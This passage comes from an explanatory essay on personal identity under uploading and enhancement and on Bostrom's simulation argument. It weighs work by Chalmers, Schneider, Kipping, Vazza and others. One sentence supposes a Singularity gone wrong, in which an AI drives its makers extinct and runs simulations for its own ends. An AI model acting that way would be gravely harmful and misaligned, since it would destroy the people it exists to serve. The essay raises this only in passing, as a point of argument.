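Opponents can run the same series in the other direction and conclude that gradual replacement is a slow way to destroy someone. They can also stop partway, accepting that a person survives gradual replacement but not copying. A ship whose owners replace every plank over the years is plausibly the same ship, while an identical one built from scratch in another harbour is not, perhaps because the first has an unbroken chain of intermediate stages. Chalmers considers this the opponents' best reply. He believes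 that an unbroken stream of consciousness is very strong evidence of survival, and a patient could stay awake through a gradual replacement but not through a scan that freezes the brain. But an unbroken stream cannot be necessary for survival if people survive dreamless sleep.

### Enhancement that ends a life unnoticed

The replacement parts discussed so far do exactly what the old ones did. People who want to merge with machines want parts that do more, and this worries Susan Schneider. She imagines someone who gets a chip to improve working memory, gets another years later to connect to the Internet, and then keeps adding more. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks in *The Future of the Mind*. Fortune quotes her as saying that such a person may, "unbeknownst to them, end their life in the process."

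Her objection would hold even if every silicon chip were fully conscious, and it would also apply to a drug or genetic treatment that changed someone as much. Psychological theories give strong support to the idea that a person could survive uploading, but they also make her worry most pressing, because they tie survival to the memories and character that enhancement might erase.

One reply is that ordinary life changes us just as much. A woman of sixty may share few memories, beliefs or wishes with the child she was at six, but we don't say the child died. Chalmers therefore thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of the mind, as long as it happened one component at a time and each stage was reasonably continuous with the last.

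The pace of change might still matter. Suppose that a person's character and memories change by 3 percent a year. After 23 years, about half of the original remains. If enhancement raises the rate to 20 percent a year, reaching that point takes about three years. Nobody can measure character in percentages, but the comparison shows that a person could go through a lifetime's change while their children were still at school. Parfit's view handles this better than a simple verdict of life or death, because he holds that psychological connections come in degrees. Someone planning a drastic enhancement might therefore have reason to care less about the person who results.

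Schneider is right that the person would not notice. Someone with new values judges the change by those values and will probably approve of it, so their approval is poor evidence that the earlier person survived or would have wanted the result. But the same is true of growing up, and Schneider does not say when acceptable change becomes fatal. The warning still gives people a reason to ask beforehand which memories, loyalties and tastes they would refuse to lose.

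### Choosing before anyone knows

Testimony from uploaded people would not show whether the originals had survived, because every successful upload would remember being the original and say that the procedure had worked. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, most will stop doubting that such people are conscious or that they survived. He may well be right about what people will believe, but getting used to a procedure is not evidence that people survive it.

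The buyer therefore has to act on rough probabilities. If a buyer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that an upload would be conscious and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that it would be the same person, then a destructive scan offers a 40 percent chance of survival. A healthy person with 40 years left would need to expect more than 100 years as an upload to come out ahead, and might reasonably refuse even a much longer life, while someone with a week to live has little to lose. To a follower of Parfit, the chance that the upload would be the same person hardly matters.

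Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He considers gradual replacement the safest method and would choose it if his biological brain became a serious handicap. Surgeons could also stop the replacement if the patient's sight or memory began to fail. This would protect against faulty parts but not against the silent fading that worries sceptics, since by definition the patient would have nothing to report.

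A nondestructive scan carries the least risk for the original person, who goes on living whichever theory of personal identity is true. It also benefits him the least, since BioDave, the original Dave, will still grow old and die in his own body. The scan may also create a second person with an interest in Dave's savings, marriage and name, so anyone ordering one would need to decide in advance what the copy is entitled to and whether anyone may switch it off.

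The few people who pay to have their brains preserved after death already face a version of this choice, because they can leave instructions about what should happen if the technology ever arrives. Chalmers suggests that reviving the original brain would be like waking a patient from a long coma, and that gradual uploading could follow. Someone who doubts that a copy would be the same person could ask for revival, and for a scan only if revival proves impossible. Some preservation methods may rule out revival, so someone who prefers it would also need to consider this when choosing a method.

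Enhancement allows more caution than uploading, because people can take it in stages. Someone could prefer devices that surgeons can remove, leave enough time between changes to notice what they have lost, and ask people who knew them before whether they seem different. These steps would not settle what makes someone the same person, but they would keep some decisions open. Schneider adds that individuals and their cultures, not AI companies, should make such decisions.

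## The argument that we may be living in a simulation

If a computer model of a brain could be conscious, somebody might one day create people who spend their whole lives inside a computer without knowing it. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, asked how we could know that this has not already happened to us. He argued that we are probably simulated unless almost every civilisation like ours either dies out before it can run such simulations or chooses not to run them. He did not conclude that we are simulated.

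### How much computing it would take

Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. Functionalists accept this, but anyone who sides with Anil Seth can reject the argument at this step. Some of the worry would remain, because somebody could feed artificial experiences to living brains. But the argument depends on large numbers, and fully simulated people would probably be easier to create in such numbers, as Chalmers (2024) points out in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*.

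Bostrom estimated that a brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years or 1.5 billion seconds each, so all the thinking in human history comes to

100 billion × 1.5 billion × (10^14 to 10^17) ≈ 10^34 to 10^37 operations

His paper gives a range ten times lower, apparently because of a multiplication error, but this makes little difference. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations a second. It could therefore run through all of human thought between 67,000 and 67 million times every second.

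These numbers depend heavily on the estimate of the computing power needed to simulate one brain. The roadmap that Bostrom later wrote with Anders Sandberg allowed for up to 10^30 operations a second, and at that rate a single run would take the same computer nearly five years. A civilisation with thousands of such computers and millions of years could still run a great many simulations.

The estimate covers minds but not the world around them. Bostrom accepted that simulating a whole universe in full detail is not feasible with known physics. But an ancestor simulation, his term for a simulated history of people like the simulators' ancestors, needs only enough detail to stop its inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. The program could leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in a very compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope.

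### The formula and the three options

Let f_P be the share of civilisations like ours that survive to a "posthuman" stage, with enough computing power for ancestor simulations. Let f_I be the share of those that want to run them and do so, and let N be the average number that each of these runs. For every real history there are then f_P × f_I × N simulated ones. If each history contains about the same number of people, the share of all people who are simulated is

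f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

The two columns below use the same value of N.

| | Survival and interest fairly common | Survival and interest very rare |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations that survive (f_P) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Survivors that run simulations (f_I) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Simulations run by each (N) | 1 million | 1 million |
| Simulated histories per real history | 1,000 | 0.01 |
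| Share of people who are simulated | 99.9% | 1% |

Even at the higher brain estimate, a planet-sized computer would need about 15 seconds to simulate the thinking in a million human histories. If each interested civilisation in the right-hand column ran such a computer for a day, N would be almost 6 billion, and about 98 percent of all people would be simulated. Because N could be this large, the simulated share can stay small only if f_P or f_I is extremely close to zero.

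Bostrom applies this share to our own case using what he calls a bland indifference principle. If you know that 99.9 percent of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing you can observe tells you which group you are in, you should be 99.9 percent confident that you are simulated. He compares this to a stretch of DNA that only a test can detect. If 30 percent of people carry it and you have not been tested, you should think there is a 30 percent chance that you do.

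At least one of these claims is therefore true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, so we almost certainly are too.

The argument doesn't show which of its three propositions is true. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom writes that people often find one of them obviously true but disagree about which. He sees no very strong evidence for or against any of them. He gives a "substantial probability" to the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we live in a simulation, but tends not to give a number. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, traces a figure of about 20 percent to one of Bostrom's papers from 2005.

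In 2011, Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki repaired a gap in the original formula. Civilisations that never run simulations might stay at our stage for a very long time and contain far more people than the histories that others simulate. With the figures in the left-hand column, only half of all people would be simulated if real histories averaged 100 trillion people and simulated ones 100 billion. One repair is to assume that the two kinds of civilisation do not differ so greatly in size, which is plausible but adds another assumption about civilisations nobody has seen.

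### What belief in the Singularity changes

A civilisation that had passed through the Singularity would probably have the computing power Bostrom describes, and superintelligent machines could work out how to make a simulated world convincing with the least computing power. Someone who expects civilisations like ours to get through the Singularity must therefore reject the first option and reassign its probability to the other two. Bostrom similarly argues that if humanity came close to technological maturity with no serious danger in sight, the first option would become less likely and both of the others more likely.

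Suppose you start with 40 percent on the first option and 30 percent on each of the others. If new evidence cuts the first to 10 percent without favouring either of the others, they rise to 45 percent each. A believer in the Singularity can still avoid the conclusion that we are simulated, but only by giving the second option a higher probability.

A Singularity that went badly would not necessarily support the first option. An AI that drove its makers extinct might keep their computers and run simulations for its own purposes. Depending on its goals, the number of simulated people could still be enormous.

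The second option requires almost every civilisation that could run such simulations to refrain from doing so. Chalmers thinks simulators would have the same motives as people who run simulations today, such as science, engineering and prediction, though ethics, expense or lack of interest might outweigh them. Ethics is the most promising of these reasons to refrain, because anyone who recreated human history in full would also recreate its plagues and massacres. But a few dissenters with large computers could produce more simulated people than have ever lived. A single superintelligence governing a civilisation might enforce a ban, but nearly every other civilisation would need a ban too. If minds beyond the Singularity are as unpredictable as Vinge believed, nobody has a good basis for estimating how many civilisations would refrain.

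Simulated people might also run simulations of their own. Each level would have only part of the computing power of the level above, so the nesting would eventually stop. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, calculates that if each simulated world produces many more, most worlds are at the bottom, where no one has enough power to simulate conscious beings. The physicist Sean Carroll sees a contradiction here, because the argument assumes that civilisations like ours could run such simulations but implies that ours probably cannot. Kipping replies that people at the bottom could still make impressive simulations without conscious inhabitants, and would find Bostrom's argument just as persuasive.

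Bostrom adds that the simulators could step in when a simulated civilisation began to use too much computing power, or end the simulation soon afterwards. If so, people inside a simulation might approach a Singularity but never get through it.

### Is living just before the Singularity a clue?

Some people argue that we should suspect we are in a simulation because we seem to live at such an important time. If the Singularity is near, we are among the last people before the greatest change in history, and later civilisations might simulate this period far more often than others. Bostrom considers a similar argument about individuals. Someone as prominent as Elon Musk might wonder why he, out of billions of people, is in such a special position. If simulators preferred famous people and filled in the rest of the population with unconscious characters, an unusually large share of conscious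 people would be famous. Bostrom calls the reasoning "murky" and does not endorse it outright.

The argument about timing is easier to judge with numbers. About 8 percent of the people who have ever lived are alive now, so living at this time is not very surprising for a real person. Suppose you begin with a 20 percent chance that you are simulated, and that half of all simulated lives are set in our period. Bayes's rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

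(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.08) ≈ 61 percent

If simulators preferred ancient Rome and set only 2 percent of lives in our period, the same calculation would give about 6 percent. We don't know which periods simulators would prefer, so we can't treat the date as evidence of a simulation.

Our position looks much more surprising if we also count future people. If trillions of people will live after the Singularity, we are among a tiny early fraction. But an early end to humanity would explain our position equally well, because few people would live after us, so our position supports Bostrom's first option as much as his third. Also, only people who know about computers are likely to wonder whether they live inside one, so it isn't surprising that those who wonder find themselves in an age of computers.

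### Musk's billion to one and Kipping's even odds

In 2016, Musk put the odds against our living in "base reality", the unsimulated world, at a billion to one. He reasoned that video games had gone from *Pong* to realistic worlds in forty years and would become indistinguishable from reality if they kept improving, however slowly. Billions of devices could then run them, so we would be unlikely to be in the original world.

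Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, points out that these odds tacitly rule out Bostrom's first two options. If either is true, we are almost certainly not simulated, so to justify odds of a billion to one, Musk would have to be at least 99.9999999 percent sure that both are false. He did mention that civilisation might end first, but his odds give that possibility almost no weight. The comparison with games also makes the assumption about consciousness easy to miss, since players have biological brains and game characters are not known to experience anything.

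Kipping combined the first two options into a single hypothesis, that nobody runs such simulations, and gave it the same initial probability as the hypothesis that somebody does. If somebody runs N_sim simulations in total, then

probability that we are in base reality = 1/2 + 1 / (2 × (N_sim + 1))

With one simulation, the probability that we are not simulated would be 75 percent, and with a thousand it would be 50.05 percent. The chance that we are simulated rises towards one-half as the number of simulations grows, but never reaches it. If humanity began to run such simulations itself, the hypothesis that nobody runs them would be false, and by Kipping's calculation we would almost certainly be simulated.

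The headline of Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* gives the odds as "about 50–50", but that figure comes from Kipping's starting assumption of equal odds. Someone who started by giving each of Bostrom's three options a one-third chance would end up with about one-third, and someone who started 90 percent sure that simulations exist would end up with about 90 percent. Kipping says that equal odds may be too generous to the simulation hypothesis because it is much more complex. His method shows what is wrong with Musk's figure, but it cannot provide a better one.

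Kipping also treats the fact that we exist as equally likely under both hypotheses. Some philosophers think we should favour hypotheses under which more observers exist. If a hypothesis with a thousand times as many observers got a thousand times the weight, the chance that we are simulated would return to more than 99 percent. Opponents, including Bostrom, find this rule hard to believe because it would let anyone support a theory by adding observers to it.

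### Evidence from inside a simulation

Bostrom bases his estimates on the physics of our world. If we live in a simulation, the world outside might have different physics, so the argument's conclusion seems to undermine its evidence.

Bostrom replies that if we are not in a simulation, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument works as before. If we are in one, simulations are obviously possible, and he counts the third option as true. This is a good answer to the charge that the argument refutes itself, but it goes slightly too far. Being in a simulation does not prove that most people like us are, because somebody outside might have run only one simulation.

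Critics of the indifference principle doubt that real and simulated people have the same evidence. The philosopher Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that the principle is doubtful if evidence is more than how things seem. On that view, somebody who sees a real tree has evidence that a simulated person lacks. But the simulated person would claim just as confidently to have that evidence. If 999 in every 1,000 people are simulated and everyone concludes that they are real, only one in 1,000 will be right. The critics can insist that this person knows the truth, but they cannot offer the person a way to check.

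In 2019, the podcaster Joe Rogan raised a simpler objection with Bostrom, that perhaps nobody has built such simulations yet and we are the original people who come before them. Bostrom agrees that this is possible, but anyone inside a simulation of our period would also see no sign that such simulations exist. If simulated people will eventually be the great majority, nearly everyone who guesses that they came first will be wrong.

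Some physicists have looked for direct evidence instead. In 2014, Silas Beane and colleagues calculated that if a computer represented space as a regular grid, the most energetic cosmic rays might arrive more often from some directions than others. Bostrom doubts that advanced simulators would use such a crude method, and thinks they could alter an instrument's readings or an observer's memory to hide mistakes. Failing to find signs of a grid would therefore rule out very little, though finding them could reveal one kind of simulation.

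### How much energy would a simulated Earth need?

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) tried to rule out the hypothesis using physical limits on computing. One limit came from the holographic principle, under which the surface area of a region of space limits how much information it can hold. Erasing one bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy, proportional to the computer's temperature. Vazza assumed a computer at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

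| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Information | Energy to store it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 10^-33 cm | 3.5 × 10^124 bits | 3 × 10^30 times the energy of the visible universe |
| Earth in full detail | 10^-33 cm | 9.8 × 10^74 bits | the entire mass of roughly 150,000 suns |
| Earth in less detail | 10^-21 cm | 1.65 × 10^51 bits | what the Sun emits in two minutes |

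The smallest detail in the last row is based on neutrinos, particles that can pass through the Earth. Vazza calculates that a coarser simulation could not reproduce some of the high-energy neutrinos that detectors have picked up.

An advanced civilisation might be able to supply the energy in that row, but the computer would also have to update every bit about 2 × 10^31 times for each simulated second. Vazza calculated that even a black hole, which seems to be the fastest computer that physics allows, would need at least 42 trillion seconds, or about 1.3 million years, to simulate one second. He concluded that no universe with the same physics as ours could be simulating it.

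Bostrom answers that critics who assume a fully detailed simulation are mistaken, because his argument needs only a world that looks real to the people in it. Simulating Vazza's less detailed Earth takes at least 4 × 10^82 operations per simulated second, whereas simulating 8.3 billion brains takes about 8 × 10^26 at Bostrom's higher estimate.

Edge and Brown (2026) make a similar case in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a commentary on Vazza's paper. They compare a simulation to a video game, which can show a car hitting a wall without simulating the wall's molecules. They also report Vazza's answer that once many people share a world and run experiments in it, keeping their experiences consistent would quickly become as demanding as simulating a planet. In April 2026, Vazza (2026) joked on Mastodon that the two sides could go on telling each other "you miss the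 point" for ever, and said he stood by his position.

The critics are right that Vazza has not refuted Bostrom. When a detector records a neutrino, a program could produce a plausible reading without simulating the particle's path through the Earth. But shared experiments still require computing power. If simulated engineers build a computer and check its answers, something outside the simulation has to calculate those answers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, which suggests that calculating those computers' answers would have added little to the computing power needed to simulate everyone's brain. It could add far more after a Singularity, when computers might do most of the thinking.

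Vazza also concedes that a universe with different physics might simulate ours. He generated a million imaginary universes with random values for six physical constants, such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity, and found some that could run the less detailed simulation of Earth. Other universes might also have different physical laws. He compares our position to that of conscious characters in *Pac-Man*, who would never guess that gravity or a third dimension exists.

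### Does undecidability rule out a simulation?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) present an argument from mathematical logic that would rule out a simulation whatever the physics of the simulators' world. They treat a final theory of physics as a set of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind contains true statements it cannot prove, provided that it can express arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. Faizal and colleagues infer that some physical facts lie beyond any algorithm and need a "non-algorithmic understanding". They conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation, because a simulation has to follow an algorithm.

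The weak step in the argument is the move from what a theory can prove to what a computer can run. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, illustrates the difference with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are either alive or dead. A living square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. There is no general method for determining whether any given starting pattern will eventually settle down. Yet a computer can always work out the next step by counting neighbours, without first working out how the pattern will end. A participant in the online discussion *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) made the same objection.

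Faizal and colleagues cite undecidable problems in physics, such as whether a material described by quantum theory has a gap between its lowest energy and the next. But "undecidable" means that no single method can answer the question for every possible material, including idealised ones of unlimited size. This does not prevent a computer from simulating a particular finite piece of material. Redden argues that to rule out simulation, physicists would need evidence that nature solves problems no ordinary computer can solve, and they have none.

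Faizal and colleagues also rely on an argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can grasp truths no algorithm can reach. Few logicians accept this argument, because it requires mathematicians to know that their own reasoning is consistent. Two other critics, Vopson and Moreno, told Popular Science that any proof that we are not in a simulation uses the physics and mathematics of our own world, which may not apply outside it. This objection is stronger against Vazza than against Faizal's group, since Gödel's theorem does not depend on physics. Redden's objection is better because it would still apply even if the world outside worked exactly like ours.

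### Could a simulated life be a good one?

Bostrom thinks people who learn they are simulated should carry on much as before, including brushing their teeth and being kind. Whether a simulated life is worth having also matters to anyone who hopes to move into a virtual world by wearing a headset or uploading their mind.

In his 2022 book *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that virtual worlds are real and that people can live good lives in them. If we have always lived in a perfect simulation, he says, there are still tables, but they are made of bits. When we say that a table is in the kitchen, we are talking about things in our own world, and what we say is true. If we discovered that we were simulated, we would learn something new about what tables are, much as people learned from physics that solid tables are mostly empty space. He concludes that life in a simulation can be roughly as good as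 life outside one.

The best-known argument on the other side comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined an experience machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing, for example, that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse a lifetime in it. He thought we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them, and to be a certain kind of person, which a body in a tank is not. He also thought we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

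Chalmers replies that the machine's user lives out a script, whereas someone in an ordinary virtual world makes choices that other people can respond to. A friendship formed there is real, and so is a novel written there. This reply answers Nozick's first two reasons well, as long as the other people are conscious and the user's choices make a difference.

His third reason is harder to answer. A virtual mountain may be a real digital object, but somebody designed it, and a person who values wild places may want one that nobody designed. City dwellers already spend most of their time among things other people made, and few think this makes their lives worthless, but they can usually leave. How much the residents of a virtual world lose depends on what they care about, so a chess player might miss little and a mountaineer a great deal.

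Chalmers's claim that our beliefs would still be true also applies better to people who have always lived in a simulation than to people who move into one. A man who enters a virtual world and meets a copy of his dead wife has not got her back, because the woman he remembers lived outside it. If he believes he has, he is deceived in the way Nozick feared.

Even people who have spent their whole lives in a simulation might be deceived if their world were small enough. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that a simulation might contain a single city, with fake news from elsewhere and false memories for anyone who seemed to have travelled. Many of the people and places we care about would then not exist, and he thinks we should hope that we are not simulated. Chalmers answers that simulating a distant friend may be the easiest way to produce detailed memories of that friend. He adds that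 even if there were a million tiny simulations of one person for every large one with a billion people, 99.9 percent of simulated people would live in the large ones. He still thinks that if we are simulated, there is at least a one in ten chance that our world is a small one.

Schwitzgebel also thinks that whoever simulated our history would be responsible for its suffering. Chalmers agrees that any creator of this world is probably morally imperfect, but he doubts that learning this would make our own lives much worse. The character of whoever runs a virtual world matters more to someone deciding whether to enter it. A visitor with a headset can take it off if the owner changes the rules, but an upload with no body to return to would need the owner's permission to leave.
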